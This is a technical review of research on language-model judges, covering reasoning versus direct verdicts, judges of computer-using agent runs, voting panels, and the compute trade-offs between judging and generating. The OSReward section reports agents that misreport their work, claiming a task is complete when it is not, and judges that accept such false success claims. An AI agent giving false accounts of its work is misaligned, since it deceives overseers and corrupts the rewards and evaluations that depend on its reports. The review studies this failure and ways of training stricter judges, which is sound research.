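The two modes often reach the same verdict, and on those items the extra tokens buy nothing. Asking the judge itself when to reason didn't help, because the Qwen3 models answered yes on more than 99% of items. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a router, a small neural network that reads a numerical representation of the question and both answers and picks a mode. Its training data records whether each mode judged a pair correctly and how many tokens it used. The router learns to

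maximize average accuracy, subject to average cost ≤ C

where C is a budget, expressed as a multiple of the cost without reasoning. Their full method, RACER, also puts extra weight on the training pairs that the router handles worst, in case later questions differ from the ones it trained on.

A repeat of the experiment used two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, an ordinary chat model and one trained on R1's outputs. The chat model alone scored 67.3%, and the reasoning model alone scored 79.9% at 4.1 times the chat model's cost. The router scored 80.4% at 2.5 times the chat model's cost, while sending items to the reasoning model at random for the same cost as the router scored 73.0%. The router can score slightly higher than the reasoning model alone because it avoids reasoning on some of the items where reasoning makes the judgment worse.

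### When the judge can see the right answer

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that reasoning helps judges least in mathematics. It tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on whether a model's solution to a problem is correct. The judges gave either a direct verdict of at most 10 tokens or a reasoned one of up to 8,192. The comparison covers 13 judges, because the other three always reason and would use up 10 tokens before reaching a verdict. The direct verdict was more accurate for 8 of the 13 in mathematics, while reasoning was more accurate for 8 on general tasks such as commonsense questions. On WinoGrande, which tests what a pronoun refers to, reasoning raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.4% to 94.6%.

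This is probably because these judges see a reference answer. With the correct number in the prompt, judging a mathematics solution mostly means comparing two numbers, and a long derivation adds opportunities for error. DeepSeek-GRM also did far better on checkable tasks when it received the correct answer. The Qwen3 judges of Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, had to find the answer themselves. Long reasoning therefore seems to help when judging still takes substantial work, and a task's subject only roughly indicates whether it does.

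Averaged over all eight tasks, the strongest judge, Phi-4 with 14 billion parameters, scored 89.6% with direct verdicts and 87.2% with reasoning. Reasoning helped Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, raising its score from 43.2% to 65.5%.

Laddha and colleagues also had the judges rate text on a scale of 1 to 5 and compared Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning, a version trained to reason at length. On summaries rated by people, Phi-4 agreed slightly better with the human scores (a rank correlation of 0.52 against 0.48). On conversations rated by two large language models, Phi-4-Reasoning agreed much better with those models (0.57 against 0.21). The tasks differ as well as the raters, so the cause is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that two judges can rank differently when they are compared with a strong model instead of with people, which matters whenever a gold judge's ratings are treated as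 correct.

Legal tasks test both reasoning and knowledge. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of answers to legal questions in Chinese, with preferences that human annotators checked against rubrics. The tasks range from recalling statutes to predicting criminal sentences and drafting indictments.

| Judge | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | On, with reference answer |
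|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | – |
| Qwen3 14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3 8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | – |
| Qwen3 4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | – |

Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning usually helps, but four of the five differences are below one point, or about a dozen pairs. These averages combine larger gains and losses on different kinds of task. Reasoning raised the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3's score by 4.4 points on legal analysis, such as weighing evidence, and lowered it by 3.6 on drafting documents. Giving the same model a reference answer helped far more than reasoning did, and brought its score almost level with that of Claude Opus 4.7 without one.

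Training a judge to reason about general preferences also helped it only slightly on law. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 scored 68.2%, 2.4 points above the chat model it started from.

### Judging what an agent did

The judges in these tests compare pieces of writing. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 27 judges on longer records of computer-using agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing in websites, phone apps and desktop programs. The judge reads the instruction, the agent's written thoughts and actions, and the last five screenshots, then decides whether the agent completed the task.

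The benchmark contains 1,019 runs, 43% of them successful. Three people labeled each run independently, and senior reviewers settled the disagreements. A hard subset of 284 runs, 70% of which failed, consists mostly of runs the annotators had disagreed on.

| Judge | All runs | Hard subset | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 69.7% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
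| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 67.3% | 66.3% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.9% | 63.0% | 30.2% | 77.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.7% | 59.2% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 69.4% | 31.1% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

The mean score on the hard subset is 52%. Most runs there are failures, so a judge that rejected every run would score 69.7%, the same as the best judge. The last two columns show whether a judge can tell successes from failures or is just strict. Claude Opus 4.8 gets about 70% of each right, whereas Qwen3-VL-30B accepts almost everything.

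Most judges err toward acceptance. Wrong acceptances outnumber wrong rejections three to one across all 27 judges, and the ratio is about two to one among the strongest. Accepting an unfinished task as complete accounts for two thirds of all errors and is every judge's most common error. On the hard subset, 17 of the 27 judges accept more than half of the failed runs.

Sun and colleagues traced this leniency to the agent's own account of its work. When they removed the written thoughts and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Varying which screenshots the judge saw changed accuracy by less than half a point. In one failed run, the agent wrote that it had completed the task, but the required command "git status" never appears in the terminal, so a judge that relies on the written account will accept the run.

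### More reasoning and repeated runs at the frontier

Sun and colleagues reran several judges with stronger reasoning settings.

| Judge | Change in setting | Gain over all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | off → on | 2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off → on | 0.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | very high → maximum | 0.6 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | very high → maximum | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | medium → very high | 1.4 points |

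They conclude that extra reasoning makes up for what weak judges lack but does little for strong ones. The table supports this only in part. The Qwen models went from no reasoning to some, while the Claude models already reasoned at length and only got a larger allowance, so we would expect the Claude models to gain less. GPT-5.5, one of the strongest judges, gained more than Qwen3.5-397B did. With about a thousand runs, a gain of 0.4 points is only about four runs. The figures do show that no strong judge came close to eliminating its errors by reasoning longer, as even GPT-5.5 at its highest setting reached only 90.4%.

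Rerunning a judge on the same input with some sampling randomness changed 6 to 9% of its verdicts but barely changed its overall accuracy. These changes cancel out for an evaluator who needs only the average, but they matter when a developer uses each verdict as a reward, because the policy may be rewarded for a behavior on one pass and not on the next.

### Why adding judges gains so little

A panel of different models could in principle outvote a member's consistent errors if the others don't share them, which repeated votes by one judge can't do. If three judges were each right on 89% of runs and erred independently, their majority would be right on 96.6%. In *OSReward*, a majority vote of the top three judges beat the best single judge by only about a point, at several times the cost.

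Laddha and colleagues give a formula for what shared errors do to a panel. If each of K judges errs with probability ε, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then the panel's average error has

variance = (1/K) × ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, three judges cut the variance to a third of a single judge's. With ρ = 0.5, three judges cut it only to two thirds, and no number of judges can cut it below half. With ρ = 1, extra judges do not reduce it.

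Laddha and colleagues found the same limit when they formed all ten possible three-judge panels from their five best small judges. The best panel scored 89.61%, compared with 89.55% for Phi-4 alone. Letting judges debate lowered scores. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0% after criticizing one another's verdicts, compared with 87.8% for a single copy. A debate between different models scored 3.3 points below its best member. They suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives debaters little to exchange, so a confident wrong judge can persuade a correct one to change its verdict.

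Sun and colleagues measured agreement between judges of agent runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged about 0.71 among the top judges. Accurate judges often agree because they are usually right, and two judges with 89% accuracy and independent errors would reach about 0.60, so kappa alone overstates how much their errors overlap. It is more telling that choosing judges from different companies hardly lowered agreement, which was 0.73 within model families and 0.71 between them.

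Judges tend to be lenient on the same runs, which explains why. When a failed run ends with a confident claim of success, most judges accept it, regardless of who built them, so the majority vote is wrong too. Adding another lenient judge adds another wrong vote. Adding a strict judge such as GPT-5.2 would catch more failures, but GPT-5.2 also rejects 70% of the hard successes.

Sun and colleagues also found that at least one judge in the pool was right on 99% of runs. They take this as a sign that the pool nearly always contains a correct verdict, but that a vote can't identify it. The figure is weaker evidence of the judges' knowledge than it seems, because there are only two possible verdicts. A pool with one judge that accepts everything and another that rejects everything would always contain a correct verdict. To benefit from the 99%, a developer would need to know which judge to trust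 on each run, which is as hard as judging the run.

### When votes make a judge worse

Voting had already lowered the accuracy of some judges in 2024. Li, Wei and colleagues (2024) built *VL-RewardBench*, a test of 1,250 pairs of answers to questions about images, and sampled up to nine judgments of each pair, with the answers in random order. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 60.3% with one judgment to 62.7% with seven, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed about the same. Going from one judgment to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's accuracy by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6.

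Li and colleagues concluded that only the most capable models benefit from extra judgments, but the way they built the test suggests a more specific reason. For most of the benchmark, they kept only pairs that four small models had all misjudged, which selects for errors that models share. On randomly chosen pairs, the Gemini models scored above 95%. Qwen2-VL-72B and Molmo-72B both averaged below 44% on the benchmark, so their usual verdict was wrong on many items and voting reinforced it. GPT-4o-mini also averaged below 50% but didn't lose accuracy with voting, so the average alone doesn't determine the effect of voting.

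Training helped more than voting did. In tests by Li and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model gained 14.7 points after other researchers had trained it to score answers one at a time.

### Training a judge out of leniency

Sun and colleagues also trained a judge to resist false claims of success. They had several strong judges label a large collection of agent runs and kept only the runs on which the judges were nearly unanimous. Unlike voting in an evaluation, which must produce a verdict on every run, filtering training data by agreement can leave out the doubtful ones.

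They fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 96,600 of these judgments. They then trained it further with GRPO on about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes that the fine-tuned judge got wrong at first but sometimes got right when sampled again.

| 9-billion-parameter judge | All runs | Hard subset | Hard successes accepted | Hard failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.7% | 39.4% | 97.7% | 14.1% |
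| After training | 86.1% | 60.2% | 66.3% | 57.6% |

The gain of 20.8 points on the hard subset is partly due to its high share of failures, since any judge that becomes stricter would score higher there. If successes and failures count equally, accuracy on that subset rises by 6.0 points, from 55.9% to 61.9%. The same measure rises by 6.9 points on the full set, so the judge did get better at telling successes from failures. The reinforcement learning stage mostly changed which errors the judge made, as it caught more failures but also rejected more successes. A 35-billion-parameter version trained the same way scored 62.7% on the hard subset and slightly lower than the smaller judge on the full set.

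The trained judge costs $1.36 to run over the whole benchmark, compared with about $45 for GPT-5.5. It writes only a brief explanation before its verdict, so neither voting nor long reasoning explains its improvement. However, its training labels come from judges that share a bias. If they all mistake a failed run for a success, the run passes the agreement filter with the wrong label.

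## Whether compute is better spent on judging or on generating more answers

Every judgment uses compute that could have produced another answer. In mathematics, a developer can do without a judge by sampling many solutions from the policy and choosing the most common final answer. This majority vote, called self-consistency, uses no compute beyond generating the solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) measured what a generative verifier adds to self-consistency on the same compute budget.

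### What a judgment costs

If the same model solves and judges, only the number of tokens matters. Let S be the number of solutions, V the number of judgments of each solution, and λ the length of a judgment relative to a solution. Measured in solutions, the total cost is

C = S × (1 + λV)

Singhi and colleagues use λ = 2 for their trained verifiers, which may write 2,048 tokens about a solution of at most 1,024. One judgment then costs as much as two more solutions. A budget of 64 can be divided like this:

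| Judgments per solution | Solutions | Cost | Chance that at least one is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (vote) | 64 | 64 | 96% |
| 1 | 21 | 63 | 66% |
| 2 | 12 | 60 | 46% |
| 4 | 7 | 63 | 30% |
| 8 | 3 | 51 | 14% |
| 32 | none | 65 for one | – |

The last column assumes a problem that the policy solves 5% of the time. Sixty-four attempts will contain about three correct solutions, but the vote picks their answer only if no wrong answer is more common. A good judge could pick out a single correct solution, but the policy may not generate one on this budget.

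Earlier papers on generative verifiers plotted accuracy against the number of solutions, which omits the compute used for judging. On these plots, a trained Llama-3.1-8B verifier that judges each solution 32 times matches the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter of the solutions. But generating and judging a solution takes 65 times as much compute as generating it alone, so the verifier uses about 16 times as much compute in total.

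### The price of beating a vote

Singhi and colleagues compared voting with verification at equal compute, using up to 256 solutions and 32 judgments of each. On MATH, the Llama verifier needed 8 times the compute to match voting. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and the verifier beat its best result by 3.8% with 128 times the compute, roughly the amount used in the largest setting they ran.

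| Model and test | Compute to match the vote | Gain over the vote's best | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, MATH | 8× | 3.8% | 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained verifier, AIME 2024 | 16× | nearly double | 256× |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained verifier, MATH | 64× | 5.4% | 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 1.7% | 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, GPQA | – | 2.5% | 256× |
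| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% | 16× |

AIME is a hard high-school competition, and QwQ-32B is a model trained to reason at length. The direction is the same in every row, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain. The MATH test used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is about five problems, and the GPQA test used 64, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two.

The verifier helps most where correct answers are rare. On the hardest level of MATH, it improved on majority voting by up to 30% in relative terms, and on AIME, which the 8-billion-parameter model mostly fails, it nearly doubled the score. Majority voting picks the wrong answer when the right one appears twice and a wrong one appears ten times. The quality of the judgments also matters. The trained Llama verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model with only a prompt to reach the same accuracy.

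It remains unclear whether judging or generating more answers is the better use of compute on graduate-level science questions. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) compared checking with voting on 100 GPQA problems, using equal numbers of output tokens and letting both methods decline to answer, and could not establish that either was better.

The case for judging is stronger when the judge uses much less compute. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* reports the compute used on AIME 2025. Generating 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and one written judgment of each took another 3.1 × 10¹⁶. A scalar model with 1.5 billion parameters scored all 32 in 4.1 × 10¹⁴ operations, 2% of the compute used to generate them. Choosing the solution with the highest scalar score did worse than the vote (60.8%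 against 66.6%), but weighting each vote by its score reached 68.8%. Methods that combined votes and scores beat the generative verifier at every budget below 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations. The difference in time was even larger. On one GPU, generating the solutions took 24 minutes, writing two judgments of each took 57 minutes, and scoring them with the scalar model took under two seconds.

### How to divide a budget

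A developer who does pay for written judgments has to choose between more solutions and more judgments of each. Singhi and colleagues found the best combination at each budget for the Llama verifier and fitted

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39

For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, a developer with ten times the budget should therefore generate 3.7 times as many solutions and judge each 2.5 times as often. For Qwen2.5-7B, the exponents are 0.75 for solutions and 0.32 for judgments per solution. For the stronger Llama-3.3-70B, they are 0.69 and 0.43, which favors solutions slightly more than the smaller Llama's exponents do. However, the larger Llama was not trained to judge, so size may not be the reason for the difference.

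The rule describes how the number of solutions and the number of judgments per solution grow, so it doesn't imply that most of the budget should go to solutions. Judging takes a share λV/(1 + λV) of the compute. When one judgment takes twice as much compute as one solution (λ = 2), that share is two thirds with one judgment per solution (V = 1) and 94% with eight.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, tested an adaptation of the rule on solutions from Llama-3.1-70B, using eight language-model judges and counting each judge call as one solution. On 500 MATH problems, it came within 0.05 points of the best split between solutions and judge calls in hindsight, but on GPQA it fell 1.2 points short. The best number of judgments depended on the kind of error the judges made. With 64 solutions, using nine judge calls instead of one added 4.8 points on GPQA and almost nothing on MATH.

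Extra judge calls lower the precision of a majority verdict when they increase false acceptances by a larger factor than correct ones. On MATH, nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong solutions from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052, and that of correct solutions from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.026. A third of the wrong solutions were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so extra calls mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, however, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter. Iyengar concludes that a developer should measure a judge's errors on a small labeled sample before dividing the compute budget between judging and generating. *CoBa* (2026) decides after each step whether to generate, check or stop, and it matches methods that use far more tokens.

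False acceptances also limit the benefit of generating more solutions. Suppose a policy solves a problem 30% of the time, and a judge accepts 93% of correct solutions and 51% of wrong ones, close to the single-call rates on MATH. Submitting a random accepted solution then gives a correct answer 43% of the time with four candidates. Generating more candidates can't raise that above 44%, even though at least one of 16 candidates is correct 99.7% of the time.

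### Eight answers judged carefully or 64 judged quickly

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic about judging in *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*. They prompted reasoning models that had not been trained as judges, and first tested them on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 mathematics solutions. The judge must find the first wrong step in each solution, if there is one. Judges are scored by F1, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms. The two judges below are Qwen models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

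| Method | Judgments per solution | 7B judge | 32B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution, once | 1 | 54.5 | 75.5 |
| Whole solution, eight votes | 8 | 60.9 | 77.8 |
| Each step, once | about 8 | 64.8 | 78.6 |
| Each step, eight votes | about 60 | 73.7 | 82.8 |

Accuracy rises with every increase in compute, and the larger judge gains 7.3 points from roughly 60 times as many judgments. Judging the steps one at a time is more accurate than voting on the whole solution with about the same compute. The extra compute is spent on more judgments, so these results don't show how much a single longer chain of reasoning would add.

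Kim and colleagues then had judges select answers from three policies on seven mathematics, science and code benchmarks. A single answer scored 38.2% on average. The process reward model in the table is a scalar model trained to score each step of a solution. The reasoning judges combine a verdict on the whole answer with verdicts on its steps.

| Judge | Best of 8 | Best of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model, 27B | 44.8% | 45.4% |
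| Process reward model, 72B | 48.2% | 50.6% |
| Reasoning judge, 7B | 50.1% | – |
| Reasoning judge, 32B | 52.0% | – |

By their estimate, best-of-8 with a reasoning judge uses about as much compute as best-of-64 with a direct judge. At that budget, the reasoning judge with eight answers does better, though by only 1.4 points when the direct judge is the best process reward model.

This result is compatible with that of Singhi and colleagues, who ask whether to use a judge at all. Kim and colleagues show which kind of judge to use, comparing reasoning judges with direct judges but not with a majority vote over answers. Majority voting isn't an option for code, one of the tasks where the reasoning judges did best, because two correct programs rarely match line for line.

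The compute needed to judge a solution, relative to generating one, also varies. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter policy writes 1,000 tokens and a 7-billion-parameter judge writes 3,000. A judgment then takes 0.3 times as much compute as a solution, compared with twice as much for Singhi's trained verifiers. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a 32-billion-parameter judge writing the same lengths, a judgment takes almost 14 times as much compute as a solution.

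The judges were also better at solving the problems than the policies were. On AIME 2024, the three policies scored between 16.7% and 23.3% when the 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge picked the best of eight answers. The judge scored 50.0% when it solved each problem itself in one attempt, so a developer who had it would do much better to let it answer. When it wrote eight answers and judged them, it scored 66.7% or 73.3%, depending on which part of its output it judged. These last results are the more relevant test of whether judging helps, but they are rough because there are only 30 problems, and they too lack a comparison with voting among the answers.

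### Picking finished answers and steering unfinished ones

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, tested a wider range of uses with their benchmark JETTS, which covers mathematics, code and instruction-following. They tested ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all older than the reasoning judges of May 2025. The score measures the judge's improvement over the policy's greedy answer, as a share of the improvement a perfect choice would give. A negative score means that keeping the greedy answer would have been better.

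| Selector | Picking one of ten answers | Steering line by line |
|---|---|---|
| Best judge (70B) | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Best judge below 70B | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Best scalar model | 0.113 | 0.195 |
| Random choice | −0.193 | −0.139 |

In the first task, large judges are at least as good as scalar reward models, but they use a lot of compute. The better protocol is a round robin, which compares every pair of answers and so needs 45 comparisons for ten answers. If a 70-billion-parameter judge writes as much per comparison as an 8-billion-parameter policy writes per answer, those comparisons take as much compute as generating nearly 400 more answers. Rating each answer separately takes less compute, but the judges gave such high ratings that many answers tied for first place.

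The second task is a beam search. The policy writes ten versions of the first line, the judge keeps the best five, the policy continues each in two ways, and the process repeats line by line. Here the 70-billion-parameter judges perform worse than a process reward model with only 7 billion parameters. That model was trained to score partial solutions, while the judges were trained to compare finished answers. The judges also use far more compute, because the search repeats the comparisons at every line.

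No judge reliably beat a majority vote in mathematics, and on code most did worse than the greedy answer. Judges did help on instruction-following tasks, where no vote over final answers is available, even when they were much smaller than the policy. Zhou and colleagues also had policies revise their answers using the judges' critiques, but the revised answers never improved on both the greedy answer and simple selection.

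### When more answers make the choice worse

In Iyengar's example, which picks the final answer at random from the accepted solutions, extra candidates eventually stop helping but do no harm. They can lower accuracy under best-of-N, which picks the candidate the judge scores highest. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, one 8-billion-parameter process reward model raised accuracy from 38.2% without selection to 40.2% with two candidates, but accuracy fell to 35.5% with 64.

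*Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (Halder and Pehlevan, 2026) explains this with a model simple enough to solve. Each answer is a single number, and the correct answer is μ. The policy draws answers from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The judge gives an answer y the score −(y − μ_J)², where μ_J is the answer it scores highest. The developer draws k answers and picks one with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where T is the temperature. At T = 0 this is best-of-k, and at very high T the choice is nearly random. The error is the squared distance between the chosen answer and μ.

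With a perfect judge (μ_J = μ), best-of-k has an error of about

(π s² / k²) × exp((m − μ)² / s²)

for large k, so doubling the number of answers cuts the error to a quarter.

Now suppose the truth is 0, the policy's answers center on 2 with s = 1, and the judge's target is −1. A random answer has an expected error of 5. Best-of-10 lowers it to about 0.56 and best-of-30 to about 0.25. The error then rises to about 0.43 with 100 answers and 0.9 with 1,000, and it approaches 1 as the chosen answer gets closer to the judge's target. At first, a higher score means an answer closer to the truth, but once the sample is large enough to contain answers beyond the truth, the judge scores those higher. Even the limit of 1 is far better than a random answer's error, so a flawed judge can still be worth using with too many candidates.

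For high temperatures, Halder and Pehlevan derive the turning point. With t for the temperature in units set by the variance of the policy's answers, the best number of answers is about

k = (4/3) × t* / (t* − t), where t* = 3C₂/C₁

C₁ = 2(m − μ)(m − μ_J) + s² and C₂ = C₁ + (m − μ_J)²

as long as C₁ is positive and t is below t*. The further the judge's target lies from the policy's answers, the larger C₂ becomes relative to C₁, and the fewer answers the developer should draw. If the judge's target is close enough to the truth, the turning point disappears and more answers always help.

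The result also holds when answers are not numbers. In Halder and Pehlevan's general version, selection helps when answers with higher scores tend to have lower error. A turning point can appear when errors are concentrated among answers with unusual scores, because drawing more answers produces more extreme scores. A possible remedy in the model is to raise the temperature, so that the top-scoring answer is not always chosen. The best temperature rises as the judge gets worse.

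The paper tests these predictions using Llama-3-8B answers to GSM8K problems, with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the judge. Accuracy peaked at a finite number of answers and at a temperature above zero, and a more detailed judging prompt lowered the best temperature. The paper describes the agreement as qualitative because nobody can directly measure μ_J for a real judge.

With a strong process reward model as the judge, the error on GSM8K fell almost steadily as the number of answers, k, grew, but far more slowly than 1/k². The fitted exponent was 0.187 for Llama-3-8B and 0.063 for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, so halving the error takes about 40 times as many answers from the first model and about 60,000 times as many from the second.

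## Whether a judge keeps up when the models it judges get stronger

The experiments so far mostly pair a judge with one policy, or with a few of similar ability, but in practice the policy keeps changing. A judge trained on one model's answers may have to assess that model's successor a few months later, when the mistakes are fewer and different. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this makes the judge's task.

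### Fifteen policies and fifteen judges

The study used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model solved problems and also judged solutions from all 15, which gives 225 pairings of policy and judge. The 4,444 problems cover mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language. All have known answers, which the judges did not see. Each judge wrote out its reasoning and ended with "Correct" or "Incorrect".

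A model's strength is the share of problems it solves, estimated from 64 attempts at each. A problem's difficulty is the share of attempts that solve it, averaged over all the models. Zhou and colleagues describe a judge by its acceptance rate, the share of correct solutions it accepts, and its rejection rate, the share of wrong solutions it rejects. The mean of the two rates is the judge's balanced accuracy, which is 50% for a judge that guesses at random.

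As problems get harder, judges accept fewer correct solutions, but the rate at which they reject incorrect ones follows no clear trend. Their written reasoning suggests this is because they tend to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, so when they get a hard problem wrong, a correct solution looks wrong to them. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error in its own working.

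A stronger policy mainly lowers the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejects. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by Qwen3-32B. Harder problems can't explain the drop, because the comparison covers only problems that every policy got wrong at least once. Acceptance rates for correct solutions were mostly above 70% and approached 100% for the strongest policies. A judge facing a strong policy therefore accepts most solutions, right or wrong. Qwen2.5-72B is also worse at mathematics than Qwen3-32B, solving about 40% of one band of hard problems compared with about 60%.

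Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to differences in the mistakes that weak and strong policies make. Weak policies contradict themselves, make simple arithmetic errors or never state a final answer. A strong policy may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there. To test this explanation, they had GPT-4.1-mini look for surface errors in nearly 99,000 wrong solutions. The share of solutions with such an error fell as the policies got stronger.

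Faulty labels could also explain some of the drop. If a benchmark's answer key is wrong, a correct solution is marked as an error, and a judge that accepts it is counted as having missed that error. Such cases make up a larger share of a strong model's few "errors". Zhou and colleagues used several programs and two language models to catch correct answers in an unexpected format, but these checks don't correct a wrong key. Faulty labels seem unlikely to explain most of a fall from 68% to 17%.

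Even with long reasoning switched on, two Qwen3 judges rejected fewer wrong solutions as the policies got stronger. Unlike the other judges, though, they got better at rejecting errors as the problems got easier.

### What missed errors cost

Suppose a developer picks a solution at random from those the judge accepted. The odds that it is correct are

odds after judging = odds before judging × acceptance rate / (1 − rejection rate)

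With an acceptance rate of 90%, a rejection rate of 68% multiplies the odds by 2.8, while a rejection rate of 17% multiplies them by only 1.08.

| Policy solves | After judging, 68% of errors rejected | After judging, 17% of errors rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 21% |
| 50% | 74% | 52% |
| 80% | 92% | 81% |

Zhou and colleagues measured the gain from judging in this way, with GPT-4o judging 64 solutions per problem, and found it was largest for weak to medium policies. This is partly arithmetic, because a policy that is nearly always right or nearly always wrong gives a judge few chances to pick a correct solution over an incorrect one. If judging multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a fixed number R, the gain is largest for a policy that solves a share 1/(1 + √R) of the problems, or 37% when R is 2.8. But R also falls toward 1 for the strongest policies, which means judging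 improves their odds less.

Judging therefore narrows the gap between weak and strong policies. In the paper's headline example, which used 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma 2 27B led Gemma 2 9B by 10.3 points before judging and 2.5 points after. Across whole subjects, judging usually closed 30 to 50% of the gap between a weaker model and a stronger one.

Zhou and colleagues see an opportunity to save money by pairing a cheap policy with a strong judge. This may suit a developer choosing among existing models, but it is less useful to one who wants to improve the best model available, because judging helps that model least.

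### When a stronger judge helps

The obvious remedy is to make the judge stronger too, and this works on average across all problems. Models that solve more problems also judge more accurately, and the relationship is nearly linear. The relationship looks different when the problems are sorted by difficulty.

On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solve 40 to 50% of the time, better solvers are reliably better judges, with a correlation above 0.9. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solves about 80% of these problems and judges with about 75% balanced accuracy, while a model that solves half of them reaches about 70%.

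On hard problems, a more capable judge is only slightly more accurate, if at all. Where the models solve only 20 to 30% of the mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solves far more than Qwen2.5-72B, yet both are about 70% accurate as judges. In the other two subjects, judges' accuracy on hard problems doesn't rise with their ability.

Some judges did worse than guessing on hard multiple-choice questions, which can be explained by their solving the question themselves and comparing answers. Suppose a question has three options and the judge always picks a wrong one. It rejects every correct answer, because none matches its own, and it rejects the half of the wrong answers that chose the other wrong option. Its balanced accuracy is then (0 + 50)/2 = 25%, compared with 50% for guessing. With ten options, the same judge would reject eight ninths of the wrong answers and score 44%, which is much closer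 to guessing.

Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solve almost all of the easiest problems, but their accuracy as judges on those problems still differs by about 10 points. Knowing the answer evidently isn't enough to find the flaw in someone else's argument. A developer choosing between two strong judges for easy problems therefore has to test them as judges, because their problem-solving scores are nearly the same.

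Zhou and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Qwen2.5-7B as judges. GPT-4o's advantage shrank on very easy problems, on very hard ones and with strong policies. A developer could use the cheaper judge in those cases, but neither judge helped much in them. With strong policies, even the largest gain was about 10 points.

The models in this study are much weaker than those of late 2026, and the newest judges reason far better. But results on the hard subset of OSReward suggest that judging has become harder as models have improved, since the best judge scored no higher than one that rejects every run.

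### Research proposals, where there is no answer key

Zhou and colleagues could measure errors because every problem had a known answer. Developers also want judges for work without known answers. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether frontier models can tell good proposals for AI safety research from weaker ones. Nobody knows which proposals would succeed, so the study used the preferences of experienced researchers as labels.

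Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them rated each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before discussion, they agreed only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to 10 pairs. This left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Scores from researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion agreed with the labels 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human accuracy.

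The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time. The others ranged down to about 41%, and none could be distinguished from guessing.

With so few pairs, we can't conclude much from a single score. A model that guessed on 92 independent pairs would score between 40 and 60% about 95% of the time, and Fable 5's score is right at the edge of that range. Fable 5 was also the best of many models, and if 19 models guessed and each had a 3% chance of reaching 60%, at least one would reach it 44% of the time. A score somewhat below 50% is also only weak evidence that a model's taste is opposed to the researchers'. The pairs share proposals, so they aren't independent, and the real uncertainty is larger than calculated here.

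Fable 5's improvement with more reasoning effort is better evidence that it has some skill. Its score rose from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort when it compared two proposals, and from 46% to 58% when it scored them one at a time. No other model improved with effort in both formats.

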